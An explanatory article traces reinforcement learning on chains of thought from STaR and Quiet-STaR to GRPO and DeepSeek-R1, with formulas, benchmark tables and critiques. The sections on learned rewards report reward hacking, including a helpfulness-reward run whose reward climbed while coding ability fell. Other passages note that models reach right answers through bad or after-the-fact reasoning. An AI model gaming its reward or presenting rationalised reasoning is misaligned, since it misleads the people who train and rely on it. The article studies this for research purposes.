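# Reinforcement Learning on Chains of Thought: From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

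## STaR and Quiet-STaR: learning from reasoning that led to the right answer

Reinforcement learning on chains of thought trains language models to solve problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. A program checks the final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, so nobody has to grade the steps. An early form of the method is STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which a group at Stanford University and Google Research published in 2022. Quiet-STaR applied the idea to ordinary text in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1.

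### How language models learn

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) on a huge collection of text, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model trained only this way is called a base model. It will answer a question if an answer is likely to come next, but it may just as easily add another question.

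Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller set of example answers. For a question $x$ with example answer $y$, it raises $\log p(y \mid x)$, the log probability that the model writes $y$. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward is verifiable if a fixed check computes it, such as a comparison with a known answer. The usual metric for such a model is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

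A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that large models do better on arithmetic and common-sense questions when the prompt contains a few examples with the steps written out. This technique, a form of few-shot prompting, does not change the model's parameters. With eight examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM set a new record at the time on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

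### The STaR loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started from the drawbacks of the two existing ways to get written reasoning out of a model. One was to fine-tune on reasoning that people had written, which is expensive and has to be done afresh for each kind of problem. Paid annotators don't always write it well, either. In one human-written set of explanations for common-sense questions, the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" turned up more than 400 times. The other way was few-shot prompting, which is cheap but usually less accurate than fine-tuning a model on a large set of questions and bare answers. Sets of that last sort, with answers and no reasoning, were easy to come by. STaR has the model fill in the missing reasoning itself:

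1. Put about ten worked examples in front of each training question and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer. (The paper calls the chain of thought a rationale.)
2. Compare each answer with the known one and throw away every attempt that got it wrong.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the attempts that remain.
4. Let the fine-tuned model attempt the questions again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

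CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, includes a question about what can be used to carry a small dog. The options include a swimming pool, a basket and a backyard. The model wrote that the answer must be something that can carry a small dog, that baskets are designed to hold things, and that the answer is therefore the basket. Because this answer matches the key, the whole text goes into the training set without anyone checking the reasoning.

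Step 3 starts from the original model every time to limit overfitting. Only the data pass from one round to the next, and they improve because a better model generated them.

The loop can get stuck because questions the model always fails add nothing to the training set. Once a round solves no new questions, the model stops improving. STaR addresses this with "rationalization". For each failed question, the prompt marks the correct option, and the model writes a chain of thought that leads to it. The prompt demonstrates the format with a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. The word "CORRECT" appears next to "grocery cart", and the reasoning below explains that groceries go in a cart before checkout. If the model's new attempt ends at the marked answer, it joins the training set with the mark deleted, as though the model had answered without the hint.

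STaR has the model reason backward from the correct answer because this is easier than finding the answer, but it also makes it easy to write something that only looks like reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues print a sampled rationalization for a question about where a town's courthouse usually stands. It says that the capital city is the location of a state's capital, then gives "center of town" as the answer, which doesn't follow. They concede that many of these rationalizations resemble template-matching more than reasoning.

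### Why filtering is a form of RL

The loop looks like supervised fine-tuning with a filter in front. Zelikman and colleagues show that it also approximates a policy gradient, the standard RL update. Suppose the model samples a chain of thought $c_i$ and an answer $a_i$ for question $x_i$, whose correct answer is $y_i$. The reward $R_i$ is the indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_i = y_i)$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over everything the model might write, the total expected reward is

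$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

Each term is the model's pass@1 on one question. To raise $J$ one needs its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters. An expectation is a sum of probability times reward over all possible outputs, and only the probabilities depend on the parameters. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is again an expectation, and sampling can estimate it:

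$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[R_i\,\nabla \log p(c_i, a_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

The indicator is 0 for a wrong answer, so that term vanishes. The term for a correct answer is the supervised fine-tuning gradient on the model's own text. So discarding the wrong answers and fine-tuning on the rest follows an estimate of $\nabla J$. Estimating the gradient from samples in this way is REINFORCE, an RL algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992.

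STaR only loosely approximates the policy gradient. It always picks the most probable next token, where the formula calls for random samples, and it takes many update steps on one batch of text. It also restarts from the original model, so the model being updated is not the one that wrote the samples.

STaR is nonetheless related to GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that REINFORCE, fine-tuning on filtered samples and GRPO each optimize some increasing function of pass@1. They conclude that refining the algorithm will not help if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. STaR had already run into this problem with GPT-2, a smaller and older model, which could not get the training loop started even on addition.

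Rationalization is one answer to that problem, and researchers were still working on variants in 2026. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws hints from a reference solution during training and removes them at deployment. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, also give the model guidance, such as the opening of a solution. They then correct the update to account for the model having written its text under a different prompt. STaR deletes the hint but makes no such correction. Without this correction, Agrawal and colleagues found training unstable. With it, their method scored an average of 3.9 percentage points higher than plain GRPO on mathematics benchmarks.

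STaR's stated inspiration was expert iteration, a method first tried on a board game. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network, the apprentice, proposes moves quickly, and a slow tree search, the expert, looks ahead from each position to find better ones. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, then guides the search, which produces stronger moves for the next round of training. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion. STaR also alternates between producing training examples and learning from them, but it replaces the search with an answer key, which can reject a bad attempt but cannot find a better one.

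### What STaR achieved

The experiments used GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters. The scores below date from 2022 and are useful now only for comparing methods on the same model.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few-shot prompting with chains of thought | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
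| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

STaR drew attention for scoring 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The comparison slightly favors STaR, because GPT-3 was fine-tuned to answer directly, without reasoning, while Zelikman and colleagues ran their loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result. The fairer comparison is with GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone, which STaR beat by 12.5 points using a training set that covered 87% of the questions.

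For addition of numbers with up to five digits, the chain of thought shows the sum worked out column by column, with carries. With few-shot prompting, the model solved less than 1% of two-digit sums. One round of STaR with rationalization raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds overall accuracy was 89.5%. A model trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps reached 76.3%. Without rationalization, the STaR model had to do well on numbers of one length before it improved on the next.

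STaR had its lowest accuracy on GSM8K, at 10.7%, though this was nearly double the accuracy from fine-tuning on answers alone. Rationalization hardly helped. It supplied chains of thought for only 1.2% of the training problems, so GPT-J mostly failed to write reasoning that led to the answer even when the answer was in the prompt.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR assumes that reasoning which ends in a correct answer is better than reasoning which doesn't. This is true on average but often false in individual cases. With five options, a random guess is right one time in five. One question in the paper's appendix asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run home. The model reasons that squirrels are not small dogs, and therefore the answer is tree. Because the answer is correct, this reasoning is used as training data. Making the sampling more random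 worsened the problem by producing more correct answers with nonsensical reasoning, and in arithmetic the working gradually became meaningless.

Models trained this way can reach right answers through faulty reasoning even when lucky guesses are rare. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where every answer is a whole number and so hard to guess. They used a version of the STaR loop, which they call final-answer RL, with 96 attempts per problem. The share of wrong final answers fell from 41.5% to 23.5%, close to the 22.3% of a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions. But human annotators found at least one mistaken step in 19.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer, against 11.4% for the model fine-tuned on human solutions. The annotators often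 disagreed, and the ranges for the two figures overlap (7.9 to 31.7%, and 4.8 to 18.0%), so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, it seems safe to say that a sizeable share of the solutions with right answers contained a bad step.

Even if the steps are sound, the model may not have used them to reach its answer. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could choose an answer immediately and then write a justification for it. Checking the final answer does not show whether the reasoning produced it or was added afterward.

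A separate criticism is that STaR's filter discards failed attempts, so hard questions have little influence on training. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, note that the gradient of pass@1 is $p\,\nabla \log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly. A question the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets a hundredth of the weight it would have if training maximised $\log p$. Their method, TRICE, maximises $\log p$, draws new chains of thought at every step and also learns from failed attempts. In their GSM8K experiments with a Google model, STaR ended without a valid chain of thought for about 20% of the training questions, compared with about 1% for TRICE.

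It is hard to say which of these differences matters most. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, since a sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum either way. The experiments of Phan and colleagues point at least as much to STaR's stale data. The model trained for many steps on one set of texts, memorised them, and wrote the same ones again in the next round. Plain filtering with fresh random samples scored 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% for STaR, though the two were within three points of each other on a second group of tasks with small training sets.

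One advantage of ignoring failures is that training stays stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that an update that lowers the probability of bad outputs can keep lowering it without limit, because $\log p$ has no lower bound, and this can severely damage the model. Training only on successes avoids this problem because it raises $\log p$, which cannot exceed zero.

### Quiet-STaR: thinking between the words

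STaR needs questions with known answers. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) remove this requirement by training on ordinary web pages. They argue that almost all writing leaves some reasoning implicit, such as the steps omitted from a proof, so a model that fills in this reasoning should predict the next words better. The model therefore writes a short hidden thought after every token.

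Two new tokens mark where a thought starts and ends. Both begin training with the embedding of a dash, which often signals a pause in ordinary text. Generating a thought at every position one after another would be too slow, so the method extends all the thoughts in a passage in parallel, adding one token to each at every step. A mask lets each thought use only its own tokens and the text before it.

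After each thought, the model makes two predictions of the next token, one with the thought and one without. A small added network, the mixing head, outputs a weight that sets how much each prediction counts. Untrained thoughts are mostly noise, so without the mixing head they would make the model's predictions worse before training could make the thoughts useful.

The reward depends on the text that follows. At each position the model writes several thoughts. For a thought $T_j$, let $X$ be the next few real tokens of the page and $p_j(X)$ the probability the mixed prediction gives them after that thought. The reward is

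$$r_j = \log p_j(X) - \log \bar p(X),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average over the thoughts at that position. A thought earns a positive reward if it makes the real continuation more probable than its siblings do, and REINFORCE then makes such thoughts more likely. As in STaR, the failures drop out: the experimenters discarded negative rewards because training was steadier without them.

Quiet-STaR rewards thoughts that help the model predict the text that follows. It doesn't check a final answer against an answer key, and the page may not contain a question. A thought that helps the model predict an author's mistake therefore scores as well as one that helps it predict a correct step. In one of the paper's examples, the page is about to explain how to make magnesium nitride. The hidden thought begins to recall the equation for the reaction, and the model then predicts more accurately that the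 next words are about heating the metal.

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on a collection of mathematical web pages, then tested it with no examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning on the tasks. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. These scores are low even for 2024 because the model had to answer directly, with no visible working. Longer thoughts led to larger gains, and comparison with a control model trained on the same pages without thoughts showed that the extra mathematical text did not account for the whole gain. In several runs accuracy later fell, which the researchers attribute to the thoughts changing their role, since nothing in training tied them to the test questions.

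The hidden thoughts also seemed to improve visible reasoning. When the model wrote out its steps and took a majority vote over eight attempts, its accuracy on GSM8K was 40.6% without hidden thoughts and 47.7% with them, a difference of nine problems out of the 128 tested. On ordinary text, prediction improved only slightly on average, and mostly for tokens that are hard to predict, such as the name of a theorem the text is about to apply.

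Quiet-STaR requires a lot of computation. With thoughts of 12 tokens and two thoughts per position, training on a passage of 256 tokens requires 6,144 tokens of thinking. The experiments fitted on a single machine with eight H100 processors, but only for a 7-billion-parameter model. The overhead continues after training because the model still writes a thought before each token it produces and cannot skip the easy ones. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to remove this overhead by training the model in stages to work without thought tokens.

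*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the web text but changes the reward. The model reasons about what comes next, then predicts it, and earns a reward if the prediction matches the text. This turns every token of ordinary text into a question with a checkable answer.

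## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1: how they were trained and how well they did

Like STaR, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from questions with known answers. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is about a hundred times larger than STaR's, with 671 billion parameters, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek applied RL directly to this base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. The company then used R1-Zero's output to help train a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released both models in January 2025 with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a revised version in Nature that September, as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

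### The template and the reward

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek placed each question in a short template that makes an answer the natural continuation. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks through the problem and then replies, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. DeepSeek deliberately left out instructions to check the work or try a second approach, to see what RL would produce without them.

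The reward has two parts, one for accuracy and one for format. For a mathematics question, the accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The model must give that answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program can find it. For a programming question, a checker runs the code against a set of tests. The format reward depends only on whether the model puts its reasoning between the required tags.

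DeepSeek's reasoning questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The science questions are multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a lucky guess could earn a reward even when the reasoning was bad. Lucky guesses also put bad reasoning into STaR's training data.

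### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards

RL for chatbots usually takes its reward from a reward model, a separate neural network trained on human ratings to predict how good an answer is. DeepSeek had used a learned reward model in its earlier work on mathematics, with some success. It decided against one for R1-Zero because of reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being any better. Retraining the reward model to close such loopholes takes computation and complicates the process.

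A reward model that grades every step could in principle catch right answers reached through bad reasoning. DeepSeek tried this and gave it up, partly because it again led to reward hacking. Defining a single step in general reasoning is also hard, as is judging whether an intermediate step is correct. People can label steps, but not enough of them for large-scale training.

The team also tried tree search, the method behind the Hex program that inspired STaR. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, so the team capped the number at each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also found it difficult to train an accurate enough network to estimate how promising a half-finished answer is, which the search requires. R1-Zero therefore writes each answer from beginning to end without search.

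### How GRPO works

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, a DeepSeek paper about a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. For each question $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then gets an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

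$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. An "answer" here is the whole text, including the chain of thought, and every token in it gets the same advantage. When a solution ends correctly, the update therefore also reinforces any wrong steps in it, as in STaR.

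R1-Zero's groups had 16 answers each. Suppose 4 are correct and all 16 follow the format, so that only the accuracy reward varies. Its mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. In general, if a share $p$ of the group is correct, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for correct answers and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for wrong ones.

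| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If all the answers are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean and the accuracy reward gives no signal. This happens often with hard questions: if the model solves a question 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in about 85% of groups. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source RL system built on GRPO, reports that all-correct groups also became more common during training, so fewer questions in each batch had any effect. DAPO therefore samples extra questions and drops those whose answers are all right or all wrong. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that this still gives too little weight to the rare correct answers to hard questions,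 and increases their advantages further.

Dividing by the standard deviation already gives extra weight to groups in which most answers are right or most are wrong. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in a group of 8 is correct, omitting the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, would shrink the advantages by a factor of nearly three. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the main variants of the algorithm as different ways of handling the standard deviation.

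The division also changes how much hard questions count. With large groups, a question with pass@1 of $p$ contributes on average

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\nabla \log p.$$

If the model solves a question 1% of the time, GRPO gives that question about ten times as much weight as the plain policy gradient does.

### The clipped update

GRPO does not simply multiply the advantage by the gradient. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of answer $o_i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each question, GRPO maximises

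$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any $\rho_i$ outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a good answer that has already become 20% more likely no longer affects the update, and neither does a bad answer that has become 20% less likely. Clipping matters because DeepSeek makes several updates from one batch of text. In an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, it sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 updates, so the model had changed by the last update. Clipping also limits how much one batch can lower the probability of wrong answers. Lowering it too far is the main danger in learning from failures.

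The second term, $D_i$, penalises drift from a reference model, which is initially the model before RL. If $s$ is the reference model's probability of the answer divided by the current model's, then $D_i = s - \log s - 1$, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The penalty was mild in the 32-billion-parameter experiment, where $\beta$ was 0.001, compared with 0.04 in earlier work by Shao and colleagues. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed drift without tying the model to its starting point.

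### GRPO compared with STaR and PPO

In the example with 4 correct answers, STaR would fine-tune on those 4 and discard the other 12. GRPO also trains on the 12, making them less likely. Shao and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Filtering out wrong answers worked better with samples from the current model than with samples from the initial model, and GRPO beat both versions. The experiment does not isolate the value of penalising wrong answers, though, because the GRPO runs also used graded scores from a learned reward model, while the filter only separated right from wrong.

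GRPO modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm for language models. It keeps PPO's clipping but changes the baseline. PPO computes advantages using a second network, the value model, which is trained to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. Predicting the reward is also difficult when only the final answer earns one, especially with long chains of thought, because the model being trained may later retract what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it needs no value model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) describes GRPO as the model scoring its own attempts, which is a little misleading. For R1-Zero, a program scores the attempts, and the group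 only supplies the average for comparison.

R1-Zero did not necessarily need GRPO. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* compares GRPO with PPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called $\lambda$ was at its usual value of 0.95, but came close when $\lambda$ was 1.0. At 1.0, PPO compares the reward an answer received with the value model's prediction. Lower settings rely more on predictions made further along in the answer, which DeepSeek considers unreliable. GRPO is therefore preferable mainly because it uses fewer computing resources and needs little tuning.

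### R1-Zero's results

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January 2025 paper. The revised version gives 77.9% as the final score, although R1-Zero's scores on several other tests, including MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, are unchanged. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the January figure to 86.7%.

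These scores date from early 2025, and the natural comparison is with o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had announced in September 2024. An early version of o1 scored 74.4% on the same exam. R1-Zero was further behind in programming, with a rating of 1444 on the contest site Codeforces, compared with 1843 for o1.

Most of the improvement during training came on hard problems. On the easier levels of MATH, accuracy soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while on the hardest level it climbed from about 55% to 90%. The answers also grew much longer, and the model began to re-examine its own steps.

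R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and could switch between languages. The model also followed instructions poorly. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model keeps to a requested format, while DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 86.1%.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek-R1 was meant to keep the reasoning and fix these faults. Its training alternates between imitation and RL:

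| Training | AIME 2024 | Hard problems in LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 17.1% |
| Stage 1: fine-tuning on cold-start examples | 59.0% | 23.2% |
| Stage 2: RL with a language-consistency reward | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| Stage 3: fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 33.2% |
| Stage 4: RL for reasoning, helpfulness and safety | 79.8% | 34.4% |

Stage 1 aims to make the reasoning readable by training the model on a few thousand "cold-start" examples, long chains of thought that give it a reasonable style before RL begins. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each question, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational tone, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The reasoning is in the first person because users find that more engaging. DeepSeek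 warns that this style reflects its own engineering choices and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

Stage 1 starts again from the base model, which had scored 15.6% on AIME, and raises the score to 59.0%. This is still well below R1-Zero's score, but training on a few thousand examples, with no RL at this stage, closed about 70% of the gap between the base model and R1-Zero. Those examples were themselves made from material that RL had produced earlier.

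In stage 2, DeepSeek ran the same kind of RL as for R1-Zero, but added a reward to reduce language mixing. The reward equaled the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistent, while training without it led to more and more mixing. It hardly changed mathematics scores and slightly lowered programming scores, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for readable output. Stage 2 also reversed most of the earlier drop in the AIME score.

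Stage 3 broadens the model and closely resembles a single round of STaR. The model from stage 2 generated several solutions to each of a large set of questions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. For some questions that no fixed rule could check, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. Then, as in STaR, it returned to the original base model and fine-tuned it on all the examples. The result scored 78.1% on AIME, level with R1-Zero, although this stage trained the base model only to imitate text.

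Stage 4 aims to make the model more helpful and safe. DeepSeek kept the fixed checks for mathematics, programming and logic, and added learned reward models for tasks that have no such check, such as writing a good poem or a tactful reply. The helpfulness reward model scores only the final reply, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward model also scores the chain of thought.

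DeepSeek did see the reward hacking it had feared. In a run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces fell, which shows that such a reward can damage reasoning even while the training curve looks good. This supports the decision to avoid learned rewards for mathematics only indirectly, because helpfulness is vaguer than the correctness of a mathematical answer.

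The last stage added 1.7 points on AIME, about half a question on a test of 30, but it was not mainly meant to raise math scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges replies to open-ended requests, the finished R1 scored 87.6%, against 24.7% for R1-Zero. However, R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on some reasoning tests, including a Chinese high-school olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%).

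R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, about the same as the 79.2% scored by the December 2024 version of o1. The base model's training data runs to July 2024, after that exam took place, so it may have included the problems. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question, including about six million in mathematics, but acknowledges that this cannot catch paraphrases. R1 also solved 75% of the 2025 exam, which took place after its release, so memorised answers cannot explain much of its 2024 score.

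### Distillation against RL on a smaller model

Stage 3 had shown how much a base model can gain by imitating good chains of thought. DeepSeek also trained much smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same 800,000 samples, a method called distillation. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o.

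DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could do as well through RL alone as by imitating R1. It trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps, and another only to imitate R1's samples.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL on the base model | 47.0% | 91.6% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |

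Distillation did better on every test and needed far less computation to train the 32-billion-parameter model. This comparison excludes the computation used to train R1, and distillation is only possible once a stronger model exists. DeepSeek also combined the two methods and found that applying RL to distilled models brought significant further gains, though it did not publish those models.

DeepSeek first tried RL on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The team saw substantial gains only with models of at least 32 billion parameters, and it advises other researchers to start with a large model. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also ran about 10,000 RL updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3%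 on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

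## Did RL make longer reasoning and self-correction emerge?

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers in the right format, but the model began to write much longer chains of thought and to go back over its own steps. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company treats this as a sign of the "power and beauty" of RL, saying that the model developed its own strategies for solving problems when given only incentives.

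### The evidence from the training run

During training, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. To track self-correction, DeepSeek asked three experts for words that signal reflection and settled on ten, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this change the model's "aha moment".

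Its example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$, where $a > 1$. The model squares both sides, rearranges, and reaches a fourth-degree equation. Later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the original equation and squares both sides again. The printed passage ends before the model reaches an answer, and the second attempt repeats the first up to that point, so it is hard to tell whether starting over helped.

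The overall word count is weaker evidence than it seems, because longer texts contain more words of every kind, and the list includes "but" and "however". In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that R1-Zero's correct answers to MATH problems averaged about 5,000 characters, eight times as long as the base model's. DeepSeek does not report adjusting its count for length, and length alone could produce a five- to sevenfold rise. The rise of "wait" from almost nothing is harder to explain this way.

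A change in the cap on response length may partly explain the timing of that rise. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the cap to 65,536, and it reports that length and performance both jumped as a result. A response that hits the cap stops before giving an answer, so it gets no accuracy reward. With a higher cap, some of these long responses can finish, and RL then reinforces the correct ones. DeepSeek's statement that the growth came solely from "intrinsic adaptation" is therefore doubtful for the last fifth of the run. But responses were already growing, and "wait" had begun to appear, before the cap changed.

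### What the base model already did

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the reflection was new. They gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, using DeepSeek's own template. One response already included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and another contained an "Aha!". Because "wait" often appears without any real reflection, the team searched for clearer phrases such as "double-check" and used GPT-4o-mini to confirm the matches. The base model showed self-reflection on a fair number of questions, and R1-Zero did so more often. RL evidently made self-reflection more common but did not introduce it.

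The base model probably picked up the habit from its training data. DeepSeek says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It also says the large amount of mathematics and code in the data enabled the base model to write plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models tend to write "double-check" while Llama models prefer "think again", and they suspect this is due to differences in pretraining data.

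Self-reflection did not reliably come with higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. For nearly half of the questions, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it. Reflection may still be useful. A model may re-check its work mainly when a solution is going badly, which would make reflection look less helpful than it is. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection may help the model explore during training.

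### GRPO's length bias

Responses may also grow because of how GRPO weights them. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the algorithm averages over the tokens of each response. If response $o_i$ has advantage $A_i$ and contains $|o_i|$ tokens, each token gets the weight

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}.$$

Suppose two wrong answers to the same question both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.0058 and each token of the long one −0.00058, a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less, and the model can drift towards them. Among correct answers, training favours short ones because their tokens get a larger boost.

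Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length. A token in a wrong answer then gets the same penalty however long the answer is. Dr. GRPO also does not divide by the standard deviation. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, responses grew along with the reward under both algorithms. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO restrained the growth and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. The bias therefore explains some, but not all, of the growth in this test.

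It is unclear whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by response length, but the code may. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO programs, and all five divided by response length even though PPO's formula does not. Still, the bias should make correct answers shorter, and R1-Zero's correct answers grew longer by about the same factor as its wrong ones.

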